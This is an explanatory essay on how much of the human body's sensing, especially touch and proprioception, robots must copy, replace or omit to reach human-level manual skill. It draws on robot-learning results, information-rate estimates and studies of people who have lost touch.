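# How Closely Robots Must Match the Human Body to Reach Human-Level Physical Skill, and When They Might

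## What it would mean for a robot to match a human body

Robotics is the engineering of machines that sense their surroundings and act on them. Most factory robots repeat one programmed movement, such as welding the same joint on thousands of car frames. A newer group of companies and laboratories wants to build a machine that can take over manual work in general, in homes and workplaces designed for people.

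A person doing manual work has skin full of sensors, springy muscles, fast reflexes, a large brain, hormones, and cells that repair themselves. A typical robot has cameras, electric motors and a neural network. Roboticists disagree sharply about how many of the human features a robot needs to reach human-level physical skill. Engineers have worked on robot manipulation for decades. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, by Rodney Brooks, describes how Heinrich Ernst had a computer-controlled arm at MIT picking up and stacking blocks by 1961. Engineers developed the two-fingered gripper a few years later, and it is still the most common robot hand.

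### A key, a pocket and a door

Hardly anyone thinks it takes skill to get a key out of a pocket and let themselves in through the front door.

The hand goes into the pocket without help from the eyes. Blindfolded people reach more slowly and open the hand wider than they do when they can see, and they may not shape their fingers to an object until they touch it, according to *The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping*. Once they touch an object, though, people can identify it quickly. *Differential effects of task difficulty on target-type switching in haptic foraging* cites an experiment in which blindfolded people identified objects by hand in two to three seconds each, with almost 100% accuracy. People searching by touch begin with all their fingers, then use mainly the index and middle fingers to examine what they have found.

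Mechanoreceptors are nerve endings that respond to pressure, stretch or vibration. Their signals travel towards the spinal cord and brain along afferent fibres. Johansson and Flanagan (2009), in *Coding and use of tactile signals from the fingertips in object manipulation*, distinguish tactile fibres, which serve surfaces that touch objects, from the fibres that serve proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and how hard one's muscles are pulling. Muscle spindles signal a muscle's length and how fast it is stretching, while tendon organs signal force. Some responses, such as the stretch reflex, don't have to wait for the brain. Loops between the muscles and the spinal cord produce this reflex, as *Modeling of Isometric Muscle Properties via Controllable Nonlinear Spring and Hybrid Model* describes.

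Now the fingers close on the key, squeezing hard enough to keep it from slipping. A greasy key needs a harder squeeze than a dry one. People set this force in advance by guessing the key's shape and friction. If the guess was wrong, the grip begins to change about 100 milliseconds after contact, according to *Hierarchical Human-Inspired Control Strategies for Prosthetic Hands*.

Prediction matters at every stage of handling an object. Johansson and Flanagan's work treats handling as a series of phases, and *Adaptivity of End Effector Motor Control Under Different Sensory Conditions* lists these as usually reach, load, lift, hold, replace and unload, separated by contact events such as the key meeting the lock. The brain compares the sensation it predicted with the one that arrives, and a mismatch triggers a correction. Because nerve signals take time, the prediction is ready before the feedback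 arrives. One proposal, described in *Human Control Model Estimation in Physical Human–Machine Interaction*, is that the cerebellum has two internal models, one that quickly predicts the sensory results of a movement and another that delays a copy of that prediction until the real feedback arrives.

Reaching and grasping also follow partly separate routes through the brain. Both routes end in the primary motor cortex, and the basal ganglia and cerebellum help join them into a single movement, according to *Neurostimulation and Reach-to-Grasp Function Recovery Following Acquired Brain Injury*. Opening the door then involves the rest of the body. Just before the arms lift a heavy object, the nervous system tenses muscles in the ankles, legs and trunk, as *Clarifying Proprioceptive Training* explains, and leaning on a heavy door presumably calls for something similar. The heart and lungs keep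 the muscles supplied, and skin that the key has worn away grows back. "Sensorimotor" describes anything that concerns this loop, from sensing through control to movement and back to sensing.

### What counts as human-level

In December 2025 a robot did much of this. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes a robot that picks up a key from a table, turns it around in its grippers and uses it in a lock. In a separate task, a robot opens a self-closing door and goes through it. Moravec's paradox is that what people find easy is often hard for machines. Both tasks came from a list of 15 everyday challenges by the roboticist Benjie Holson, who expected robots to need years to complete them. The company's robot completed 11 of the 15 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

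That is still some way from a robot that can open doors. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) estimated that the robot took about five times as long with the key as a person would, and they found no demonstration with any other lock. The robot turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to them that its training had covered those particular locks. They were looking for transfer, which means success on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data.

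A human-level robot is one that does most manual tasks an average adult can do, about as reliably, in places not prepared for it. This excludes a robot that excels at only one task, but it doesn't require the skill of a surgeon or watchmaker. A robot that opens a door only half the time isn't reliable enough, and one that needs a special handle depends on a prepared place. The definition doesn't require human speed, which would make the target harder to reach. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but they don't regard this as the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day and a household robot can work while its owner is out.

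Robots have already matched people at single tasks, but matching them across the range of tasks in a home is a different target. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows warehouse items from books to bags of sweets, works at close to human speed, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse systems are more than 99% reliable. But Vulcan works in a zone without people and can barely move from its spot. A home robot would have to work around people and cope with new pans and moved furniture, since its owner will not want to retrain it each time. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reported a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots fail at roughly 88% of household tasks. This is compatible with Physical Intelligence's 11 out of 15, because the company gathered data for each of its tasks separately and counted a task as done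 even when the robot often failed at it.

Being able to do every manual job is an even harder target, and a robot could meet the definition above and still be unable to replace a plumber. According to Brooks, the commercial case for humanoids rests on a machine that can do "any manual task that humans can do". Those tasks include assembling flat-pack furniture, which Rivière and Denain placed in their lowest category, early research.

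Another scale, from the survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), measures how much supervision a robot needs. It runs from L0, where a person controls every movement, to L5, where the robot pursues general goals in the open world. A human-level robot would rank near the top. The survey found no evidence of sustained, unattended operation across a broad domain, even at L4.

### How a current robot works

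Current robots sense mostly through cameras. Sensors in the joints measure position and speed, which gives the robot rough proprioception. Some robots also have force or touch sensors. The actuators, the parts that produce movement, are usually electric motors, and each arm usually ends in a gripper.

Engineers seldom write out the movements for a task like using the key. Instead, an operator performs the task through the robot by teleoperation, which is remote control by a person, either to do work or to record training examples. According to Holson, whom Brooks quotes, the usual equipment is either two copies of the robot, one of which follows as the operator moves the other, or a virtual-reality headset with hand controllers. The operator repeats an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. The recordings are incomplete because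 the operator generally feels no force at the robot's wrists, has no sense of touch through its fingers, and can do little with the fingers except open and close them. Holson guessed from videos that such robots were precise to 1–3 centimetres. Putting a key in a keyhole requires much finer precision, so his guess was soon out of date.

A network that learns this way from scratch can do one task. To handle more tasks, developers build robot foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data and then used, often after further training, to control robots. The usual kind is a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs movements. *HOST* (2026) traces these models back to RT-1, which learned from a large collection of robot demonstrations. RT-2 then combined robot data with a model that had already learned from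 images and text on the web, so that concepts from the web carried over into control. Later models added data from many different robots.

In the notation of *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, the trained network is a function

$$\pi_\theta : (o_{t-k:t},\; g_t) \rightarrow a_{t:t+H-1}$$

where $o$ stands for the latest observations, $g$ for the instruction, $a$ for the next $H$ actions and $\theta$ for the numbers that training adjusts. Many systems carry out only part of the predicted sequence before they take new images and predict again. Faster controllers drive the motors in between. One difficulty is that there are several good ways to pick up a key, and a network that averages a grasp from the left with a grasp from the right may close on nothing. Many recent models avoid this by starting from random noise and refining it, step by step, into one complete movement.

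Broad robot training makes a large difference. When Physical Intelligence adapted its robot foundation model to Holson's tasks, using under nine hours of new data for most of them, the robot succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and got 72% of the way through. The company gave the same kind of further training to an ordinary vision-language model with no robot experience, which never succeeded and got 9% of the way through.

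Transferring a skill to a robot with a different body takes extra work. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* that the goal "lift the cup" carries over from one robot to the next, while the grasp changes with the number of fingers. The extra work can be modest. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that a Google DeepMind model adapts to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Recovery from mistakes, which people manage easily when they drop a key and pick it up, has had less attention. Domae and colleagues sorted 21 systems and groups of methods by the stage at which most work remained, and placed none under safe stopping and recovery. They took this as a sign that few researchers had reached that stage.

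### Copy, replace or omit

A robot could match a person in the result of a task, in the function of each body part, or in the physical process inside that part. When a person uses a door key, the result is an open door. One function is to keep the key from slipping. The physical process involves skin deforming, mechanoreceptors firing and signals travelling up afferent fibres.

A robot can easily match one of these without matching the others. A gripper that always squeezes hard gets the result with little need to detect slip, as long as the object is sturdy, like a key. Other robots perform the function by a different process, using a small camera inside the fingertip. According to Communications of the ACM's *Why Dexterous Hands Matter for Embodied AI*, such fingertips resolve contact shapes at 30 to 100 micrometres. A person needs two points to be about 3 millimetres apart to feel them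 as two. The measures are not quite equivalent, but the robot fingertip is clearly good. The same article nonetheless judges robots to be far from the versatility and reliability of the human hand when sensing, movement, control and durability have to work together.

A robot builder can copy a given part of the body, replace its function or do without it. The SharpaWave hand, which Google DeepMind's model controls on a humanoid, comes close to a copy, with five fingers and 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). Functional replacement means getting the effect of a biological part from a different and usually simpler mechanism, as aircraft fly without flapping. Suction cups replace fingers in parcel warehouses, and Brooks notes that soft packaging evolved along with them. Some replacements therefore work because people have changed the world to suit them, which the definition of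 a human-level robot does not allow for. According to Holson, Physical Intelligence's robot did without force sensing when it turned its key.

How closely a robot must match the human body depends on the task. Wheels replace legs well in a warehouse but badly on stairs. The necessary match is also hard to infer from studying people. If numbing someone's fingers makes them clumsy, that is good evidence about how much a person relies on touch, but weaker evidence about whether a machine that learned without touch needs it.

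Brooks, who led a humanoid group at MIT and founded Rethink Robotics, thinks skill depends on the whole body working together. He argues that dexterity draws on rich touch and force sensing and often involves the elbows, legs and feet. He also suspects that people follow a plan and adjust it as they go in response to what they sense, while robot learning mostly maps current sensor readings straight to the next action. If he is right, recordings of movement leave out much of what a robot has to learn, however many are collected. He does not call for artificial flesh, and he expects that in fifteen years there will be plenty of humanoid robots that look like neither people nor today's humanoids.

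The opposing camp holds that engineering can reach the same results by shorter routes. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence believe that robots have been held back more by a lack of intelligence than by their hardware, and that one general model can run many different bodies. Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* summarises their view. (Everyone here has a stake, including Brooks, whose present company makes wheeled warehouse robots.) Holson's tasks are good evidence for them, since the robot succeeded at about half with broad training and at none without it. Yet it failed two of the hardest tasks purely because of its body. Its gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve, and it could not peel an orange without a metal tool. The camps disagree about whether sight and a great deal of data can replace missing senses across thousands of tasks, at a person's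 reliability. They can for some single tasks, but a 52% success rate, after practice on each task, does not prove that they can across thousands.

### Four ways to put a number on the body

A biological anchor is a quantity that researchers measure in living things and use to estimate what a machine will need. Four recur in arguments about robots.

Counting sensors is the most direct way to compare a robot's body with a human's. Brooks cites about 17,000 sensitive mechanoreceptors in the hairless skin of one hand. But a count can overstate how much a hand senses, because neighbouring sensors may carry nearly the same information.

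Mechanical freedom is the number of independent ways a body can move. The human hand has 27 bones and more than 30 muscles, according to Communications of the ACM, but neither number measures its degrees of freedom. More freedom does not always make a body easier to control. An arm can put the hand in the same place with many combinations of joint angles and muscle pulls, and *Closed-loop coupling of both physiological spindle model and spinal pathways* lists this surplus among the problems of reproducing human reaching in a robot.

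Computing power is measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations per second. FLOP alone means the total number of operations, for instance over a model's entire training. The brain's computing power can't be measured directly, so estimates depend on which events in a nerve cell researchers count as computation.

The amount of experience means the hours of practice behind a skill. Nine hours of key-turning is far less than a childhood of practice, but this comparison leaves out the robot data used earlier to train the foundation model and whatever the child inherited through evolution.

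All four numbers describe a working human body, so they show what is enough for a machine with the same arrangement of parts. A machine with a different arrangement may need less or more. An anchor is therefore most useful for a part that a robot has to copy, and of little use for one it can omit. The four also affect one another. A robot with very few touch sensors may need more experience to do the same job, and no one has worked out how much more.

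## How much the human senses take in

Corniani and Saal (2020), in *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body*, estimate that about 230,000 fast nerve fibres carry fine touch from the skin of a young adult, with a plausible range of 200,000 to 270,000. This figure excludes fibres for pain and temperature, and the slow fibres that mainly serve affectionate touch. Earlier estimates ranged from about 45,000 into the millions. Touch fibres are hard to count because nerves also contain fibres for muscle sense and for commands to the muscles, and a skin sample covers only a tiny patch. Corniani and Saal therefore combined fibre counts near the spinal cord, tissue samples, electrical recordings from single fibres in people, and tests of how far apart two touches must be for a person to feel them as separate.

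The hairless skin of the two hands makes up about 2.5% of the body's skin but has 15% of its touch fibres. A fingertip has about 241 touch fibres per square centimetre, compared with 58 in the palm, 13 in the arms and 9 in the trunk.

The figure of 17,000 mechanoreceptors that Brooks cites for one hand is Johansson and Vallbo's 1979 estimate of the number of nerve fibres carrying touch signals from the hand towards the brain. A single fibre can branch to dozens of receptors, so the hand has many more receptors than fibres. Corniani and Saal calculate that it has more than 155,000 Meissner corpuscles, and these are only one of the four main kinds of touch receptor.

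The table compares these counts with the sensors of a typical robot. The figures for muscles and balance are order-of-magnitude estimates from textbooks, much less precise than those for touch.

| Sense | In a person | In a typical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | About 100 million photoreceptors (light-sensitive cells) and 1 million optic nerve fibres per eye | A few cameras, each with about 2 million pixels at high definition |
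| Hearing | About 12,000 hair cells per ear | Microphones, seldom used for handling objects |
| Touch, one hand | About 17,000 fibres | Often none; some hands have pressure pads or fingertip cameras |
| Touch, whole body | About 230,000 fibres | Usually none |
| Muscle length and force | Tens of thousands of muscle spindles, and fewer tendon organs | A position sensor in each motorised joint; sometimes force sensors at the wrists |
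| Balance | Five organs in each inner ear, with tens of thousands of hair cells | An inertial sensor that measures three rotation rates and three accelerations |

The last row shows that the differences in the table are not all deficits for robots. Three of the five balance organs in each ear respond to rotation, and the other two respond to tilt and straight-line acceleration. A robot's inertial sensor measures the same things with six numbers, and legged robots can walk using it.

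### What the four kinds of touch fibre signal

The hairless skin of the hand has four kinds of touch fibre. Each is either fast-adapting or slowly adapting, and either type I or type II. Fast-adapting fibres fire only while the skin is moving, while slowly adapting fibres also respond to steady pressure or stretch. Type I fibres end near the surface and cover a small patch of skin, and type II fibres end deeper and cover a larger one.

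| Fibre | Usual receptor | Responds to | Number in one hand | Patch of skin per fibre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-adapting, type I | Meissner corpuscle | Faint vibration, as when an object starts to slip | about 7,300 | 13 mm² |
| Slowly adapting, type I | Merkel cells | Gentle indentation, which reveals shape and texture | about 4,250 | 11 mm² |
| Slowly adapting, type II | Ruffini ending | Stretching of the skin | about 3,230 | 59 mm² |
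| Fast-adapting, type II | Pacinian corpuscle | Rapid vibration | about 2,200 | 101 mm² |

Meissner corpuscles are most sensitive to vibration at around 50 cycles per second and Pacinian corpuscles at 200 to 300, according to *Vibrotactile mapping of the upper extremity*. Someone unlocking a door presumably uses all four kinds of touch receptor. The Merkel cells respond to the key's edges, the Meissner corpuscles to any slipping, the Ruffini endings to the drag on the skin as the key turns, and the Pacinian corpuscles to the key's rattle in the lock.

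This division of labour is a simplification. Corniani found in her doctoral thesis that information about a touch is spread across the classes of fibre, so a robot hand with only a slip detector and a pressure pad would not necessarily have half of human touch.

The Pacinian count is also uncertain. It agrees well with dissections of foetal fingers, but a dissection of elderly people's hands found only about 300 corpuscles per hand. Corniani and Saal accept that the true number of these fibres could be half their figure or less.

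### From a count to bits per second

A fibre count gives the number of lines but not how much travels along them. The usual unit for that is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Most nerve fibres signal in brief electrical pulses called spikes, so a rough information rate is

$$R = N \times f \times b$$

where $N$ is the number of fibres, $f$ the number of spikes each one fires per second and $b$ the number of bits per spike. To estimate $b$, physiologists can present a varying stimulus, record the spikes, try to reconstruct the stimulus from the spikes alone, and measure how good the reconstruction is. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use 2 bits per spike, and report that many types of nerve cell fall between 1 and 4.

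The tip of the index finger has about 1,000 touch fibres. If each fires 50 times a second, the sum is

$$1{,}000 \times 50 \times 2 = 100{,}000 \text{ bits per second}$$

The firing rate is the least certain of the three numbers. Zheng and Meister's figure of 50 spikes per second is for strongly stimulated fibres in the optic nerve, and touch fibres may fire at a different rate. Fast-adapting fibres are silent when a finger rests still on a table, while a strong vibration at 250 cycles per second might make a Pacinian fibre fire on every cycle. The fingertip delivers 10,000 bits per second if each fibre fires 10 spikes per second at 1 bit per spike, and a million if each fires 250 at 4 bits per spike.

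The multiplication also assumes that no two fibres carry the same information. That is roughly true of the eye, where one nerve cell of each type covers each point in the visual field with very little overlap, but not of skin. Corniani and Saal's densities and patch sizes imply that any point on a fingertip lies within the patches of roughly 18 fast-adapting and 8 slowly adapting type I fibres. These fibres aren't entirely redundant, since each patch contains several separate hot spots and the pattern across fibres may locate an edge more precisely than any one fibre could. Still, because of the overlap, 100,000 bits per second is better treated as an upper limit at the assumed firing rate.

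The signals that touch fibres carry also depend on how the finger moves. Loeb (2013), who ran a company that made touch sensors, argued in *The problem with robots* that these signals depend at least as much on the chosen movement as on the object. For example, a finger can feel a key's teeth by stroking it and its hardness by pressing on it.

A camera produces far more data than a fingertip. At high definition it records 1920 × 1080 pixels 30 times a second, typically with three colours at 8 bits each. That is about 1.5 billion bits per second, as much as 15,000 fingertips produce. Much of this is repetition, because neighbouring pixels and successive frames are usually similar. The New York Times (2024) puts a compressed high-definition video stream at about 5 million bits per second, still as much as 50 fingertips produce. The same formula gives 23 million bits per second for all the touch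 fibres in the body and 100 million for one optic nerve.

A good camera on a robot's head doesn't give the robot a sense of touch. It can't show how hard a finger is pressing on a key, because the finger blocks the view, and extra pixels won't help. A camera inside a soft fingertip can record how the skin deforms, and it has plenty of capacity for the information a human fingertip would send. The difficulty with robot touch is therefore getting the right data from where the finger meets the object, and is unlikely to be a shortage of data.

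### A billion bits in, ten bits out

Sight accounts for nearly all of the best-known estimate of what the senses take in. Zheng and Meister begin with the cones, the photoreceptors people use in daylight. A cone's voltage varies over a range about 100 times larger than its background noise, and it can change about 20 times a second. The standard formula for a noisy channel then gives

$$20 \times \log_2(100^2) \approx 270 \text{ bits per second}$$

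for each cone. One eye has 6 million cones, so its capacity is about 1.6 billion bits per second, which Zheng and Meister round to a billion.

They then measure what comes out. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character resolves only about one bit of uncertainty, so the typist is working at 10 bits per second. The general formula is

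$$I = H(A) - H(A \mid C)$$

where $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about what the person will do next and $H(A \mid C)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the task and everything so far are known. The subtraction removes variation that makes no difference to the task, such as whether a keystroke takes 91 or 92 milliseconds.

Zheng and Meister argue that slow fingers are not what limits the typist, citing a champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded. He first inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, and in that time he had to take in one arrangement out of roughly $2^{65}$. That is 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second, with hardly any movement needed. People memorise binary digits at about 5 bits per second. In laboratory tasks where people moved their forearms quickly between targets, the best performance was 10 to 12 bits per second. Reading and recognising objects reach higher rates, up to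 about 50 bits per second, but this barely narrows a gap of 100 million to one.

That gap shrinks to a ratio of about 10 million if measured at the optic nerve, because the retina first compresses the signal at least tenfold. The ratio also compares the most the cones could carry with what people actually do, and Zheng and Meister note that nerve cells seldom run at full capacity. The gap remains even after allowing for both points.

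The more serious objection is that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Another neuroscientist, Anthony Zador, described the finding to Scientific American as a speed limit on "our conscious thoughts".

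Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, uses the same Rubik's cube to explain the omission. A skilled solver makes only a few choices a second about which face to turn. Each turn also requires placing the fingers, steadying the grip, coordinating muscles and correcting by touch, but these don't add to the total because they all serve a choice already counted.

Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly as a question of what the brain absorbs. In their example, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The visual parts of their brains partly rewired, but the kittens learned only about 2 bits, because the experience narrowed the likely angles of a line from a range of 180 degrees to about 40. This is a good argument against the idea that the brain unconsciously stores whole scenes, but it has little bearing on the unconscious processing a person uses to regain balance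 after tripping on the stairs.

The missing part is hard to quantify. The brain-implant company Paradromics roughly estimated posture alone at about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints, 10 possible positions for each and 10 updates a second. But this treats the joints as independent and every difference in posture as meaningful, which Zheng and Meister's method is meant to avoid. The estimate measures how long a description of the body would be, and much of that description may not matter.

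Sauerbrei's objection is decisive for robots because the typing estimate treats the force of a keystroke as noise, and force is a large part of what a robot has to get right. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralysed person could direct an exoskeleton with a few spoken words, such as a request for a sip of beer, but this works only if the exoskeleton can already find the glass, grip it and tilt it without spilling. Ten bits per second is roughly the rate at which a person would have to instruct a competent robot, and it doesn't indicate how much information the robot needs to be competent.

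### A percentage that means nothing

In June 2025 someone posted an estimate to a public mailing list that AI could do 1 to 15% of the brain's signal processing. The author, who says that an AI generated all the numbers, started with 100 billion nerve endings that could send the brain 5 trillion signals a second, and assumed that the body reduces those signals to between 50 and 500 million. The author then credited AI with the 0.02 to 0.03% of signals that carry words and numbers, and with about 80% of the signals that affect how people interpret those words, which the author put at 0.22 to 12.3% of the total. The 80% came from AI's supposed success rate at detecting sarcasm.

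The count of a hundred billion nerve endings is too high by a factor of several hundred. A person's two eyes have about 200 million photoreceptors, which far outnumber all the other sensors in the table above. The AI may have confused nerve endings with nerve cells in the brain, which number about 86 billion according to *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms*. The final step is also wrong, because the post's own percentages combine to about 0.2 to 10%.

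The estimate would be wrong even with better numbers, because the share of sensory signals doesn't measure the share of ability. By the sums above, two optic nerves carry about 200 million bits per second and the whole skin about 23 million. A blind person lacks roughly nine-tenths of that combined flow, but nobody would say that blind people have only a tenth of a sighted person's abilities, and they can find a key in a pocket just as well. By the same reasoning, a security camera would be nearly equal to a human eye.

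### How much a task needs

A more promising approach starts from the task. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) builds on the data rate theorem, which gives the least information a controller needs to steady something that would otherwise run away. If small errors grow in proportion to $e^{\lambda t}$, the controller needs

$$R > \frac{\lambda}{\ln 2} \text{ bits per second}$$

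A person standing still is roughly an upside-down pendulum, for which $\lambda = \sqrt{g/l}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $l$ is the height of the weight above the pivot. With the weight one metre above the ankles, $\lambda$ is about 3.1 per second, and the minimum is about 4.5 bits per second for swaying forwards and backwards. A weight only 10 centimetres up topples faster and needs about 14 bits per second. Both numbers are tiny compared with the tens of thousands of hair cells. But a person needs more than the minimum, because sensors are noisy, nerve signals arrive late, and people want to do better than just avoid falling over.

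The theorem gives no useful minimum for anything already stable, but the 2026 paper derives one for such cases too. In one example, a controller has to keep a randomly flipping switch in the right position 70% of the time. The information it needs depends on how often the switch flips and how often the controller must be right, not on the number of sensors. Deriving a minimum for a key in a pocket full of coins would be much harder, because someone would first have to write down how the key, coins, cloth and fingers all push on one another.

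Sensor counts are still useful as a measure of how much information is available. Corniani and Saal found that, across the body, the spacing of slowly adapting type I fibres has a correlation of 0.93 with how far apart two touches must be for people to feel them as two. Touch is coarser where the fibres are farther apart, and neither a brain nor a neural network can recover detail that the skin did not register.

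But people manage with very different numbers of touch fibres. Corniani and Saal estimate that someone over 80 has about 160,000 left, and the density of Meissner corpuscles in the fingertip falls more than threefold between young adulthood and old age. This dulls touch, yet many people of that age still cook, sew and unlock their front doors. So even a human body doesn't need 230,000 fibres for everyday manual work, although an 80-year-old also has a lifetime of practice that a new robot lacks.

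## Whether skilled hands need a sense of touch

People over 80 have lost about 30% of their touch fibres. Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden tested a more extreme loss by completely numbing a woman's fingertips. Brooks describes two videos of her. In the first, she takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numb, she fails many times to pull a match from the box, fails to pick up another that has fallen on the table, and goes back to the box to straighten the matches. When she finally has one, she fumbles it into position before striking it. The task takes her about four times as long.

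Brooks thinks the videos show that humanoid robots will need a better sense of touch than any laboratory has yet built. A robotics researcher who signed himself Oliver drew a different lesson in the comments. The woman had relied on touch all her life, yet she needed only about 20 seconds to find a way of lighting a match without it. He was sure that with many more tries she would do about as well numb as not. (He did agree with Brooks that sensing will matter for dexterity in the end.)

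A larger experiment suggests that practice may not help so quickly. Ung, Magnotti and colleagues (2025), in *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, numbed the thumb, index finger and middle finger of 11 people, who then moved metal pegs between a tray and a set of holes half a millimetre wider than the pegs. Everyone finished, but they took longer and pressed with different forces. Injections of salt water had no such effect. The participants also watched their hands more closely. In the first of two experiments, their eyes normally led the hand by about 160 milliseconds when they placed pegs, and numbing cut this to about 70. Each participant placed 160 pegs with the numbed hand in one session and showed no consistent sign of learning, though Oliver's guess may still be right over weeks.

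### What a slipping object tells the hand

Suppose a thumb and finger hold an object from opposite sides. If the object weighs $L$ and the friction between skin and surface is $\mu$, each must press with a force of at least

$$G = \frac{L}{2\mu}$$

A 200-gram glass weighs about 2 newtons. If two fingers hold it from opposite sides and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, each finger has to press with 2 newtons, or 4 if water halves the friction. People can't see friction directly, so they guess it and correct the guess by feel.

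*Role of Tactile Noise in the Control of Digit Normal Force* explains that skin receptors signal when contact begins, where it is, and the strength and direction of the force. When part of the fingertip starts to slide, fast-adapting fibres fire and the grip tightens, often before the whole object moves. But not every force depends on this kind of correction. The experiment in *Distinct sensorimotor mechanisms underlie the control of grasp and manipulation forces* separated the force that holds an object from the forces that move and turn it. People planned the holding force before the lift and kept it steady, but they relied on touch and sight to adjust the other forces once the object was in the air.

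People with numb fingers can't feel when an object starts to slip. Several experiments found that they squeeze harder to compensate, but this doesn't always prevent drops. *Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture* (Miall, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which 7 out of 10 people dropped an object when their fingertips were numb, which none of them would normally do.

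A sturdier grasp seems to need less touch. In *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits*, people lifted a 665-gram device with three numbed fingers, or with five fingers, some of them numb. Nobody dropped it, and their grip force hardly changed. Earlier experiments had used a pinch between two numb fingers and objects of 50 to 400 grams. The researchers suspected that feeling elsewhere in the hand and forearm had compensated, which would mean the volunteers were still using some touch.

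### People who live without touch

A few people have permanently lost their sense of touch and proprioception through damage to the large nerve fibres that carry both. Miall and colleagues studied three of them, known as IW, GL and WL. Their muscles work normally, and they still feel pain and temperature.

The researchers asked them about 18 everyday manual tasks, all of which healthy adults find easy. Only two were easy for all three. GL and WL rated the eight hardest tasks as difficult or impossible. IW found only two difficult, but he has worked out ways of doing many of the rest. To pick up a pencil, for example, he presses on its tip with his other index finger to lift the shaft off the table. All three generally avoided pinching things between thumb and fingertip. When GL tried to pinch a narrow cylinder this way, it slipped, so she began clamping it between her thumb and the side of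 her index finger. Small objects are especially hard. Another patient, whom Miall and colleagues cite, took about 14 minutes on a standard pegboard test, ten times as long as usual.

IW is the most encouraging case for building robots that rely on cameras. He lost touch at 19 and taught himself to move again over several years by watching his limbs and thinking about each movement, according to *Control of wrist movement in deafferented man*. Moving requires his constant attention. He has to plan every action, even sitting, and a head cold sends him to bed because he can't think clearly enough to move, as *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* reports. Others have recovered less. GL gave up walking because it was too demanding, according to *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements*. A patient known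 as GO could tap his fingers and trace shapes while he watched them, but lost this ability after about 30 seconds without sight. His hands were "relatively useless to him in daily life", as quoted in *The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping*.

A robot has some advantages over IW. Position sensors in its joints give it a rough form of the proprioception he lost, and it can watch its hands without tiring. IW, however, has a human brain and had 19 years of ordinary experience before his illness. His case shows that sight can support most everyday manual tasks if the controller is good enough, but it doesn't show whether a robot's neural network is good enough.

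One of Brooks's commenters raised a similar case, Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks called this a red herring. Stenger works as a law clerk, and he judged from videos that her dexterity is far below what factory work or nursing requires. He added that many people with no arms live great lives but can't do factory jobs unless someone restructures the work, and that humanoid companies promise to make restructuring unnecessary. This is a fair reply to a company that promises to replace any manual worker, but a weaker objection to the goal of a human-level robot, which only has to do most of what an average adult can do. IW can do nearly that range of tasks, though probably not as reliably.

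### Why Brooks expected cameras to fail

Brooks's September 2025 essay relies on the history of machine learning as much as on anatomy. He argues that the data behind neural networks' great success with speech, images and text was never raw, though developers often credit that success to letting the networks learn everything from raw data.

Speech recognition systems typically sample sound 16,000 times a second, boost the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cut the signal into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, and split each frame into frequency bands. Many of these methods came from telephone engineers, who had to find out how far they could compress a voice and keep it intelligible.

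With images, software first arranges the camera's stream of numbers into a grid that keeps neighbouring points together. The network then looks for the same small patterns at every position in the grid. Kunihiko Fukushima based an early version of this design on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys.

Text also needs preparation. Software breaks it into fragments, and roughly 50,000 different fragments are enough for English. The language model GPT-3 turned each fragment into 12,288 numbers that reflect how people use it. Writing was already a way to record language so that someone elsewhere could read it later.

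In each case, people had found a form that kept the important information, because they wanted to store it or send it to others. No one has done this for touch, which has no equivalent of the photograph or the telephone call. Brooks concludes that trying to teach dexterity without being able to measure, store and replay touch is "an expensive mistake". He mainly has in mind two humanoid companies, Figure, which planned to train its robots on first-person video of people, and Tesla, which had workers fold T-shirts while wearing helmets and backpacks fitted with five cameras. He prefers an experiment at MIT in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed parallel to it, about 10 centimetres away. The person's fingers move the robot's fingers, and touch sensors on the robot hand record its contact with objects.

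The history is a good reason to expect well-prepared touch data to help, but it doesn't show that learning must fail without it. Later image networks dropped much of the built-in structure that Brooks describes and did at least as well once they had enough data. Brooks's argument also assumes that dexterity requires touch data, and the evidence for that comes from people, who grew up using touch. One commenter pointed out that an algorithm might learn the same task from entirely different inputs. Brooks replied that he had nothing against other sensors and was claiming only that ordinary colour cameras would not be enough.

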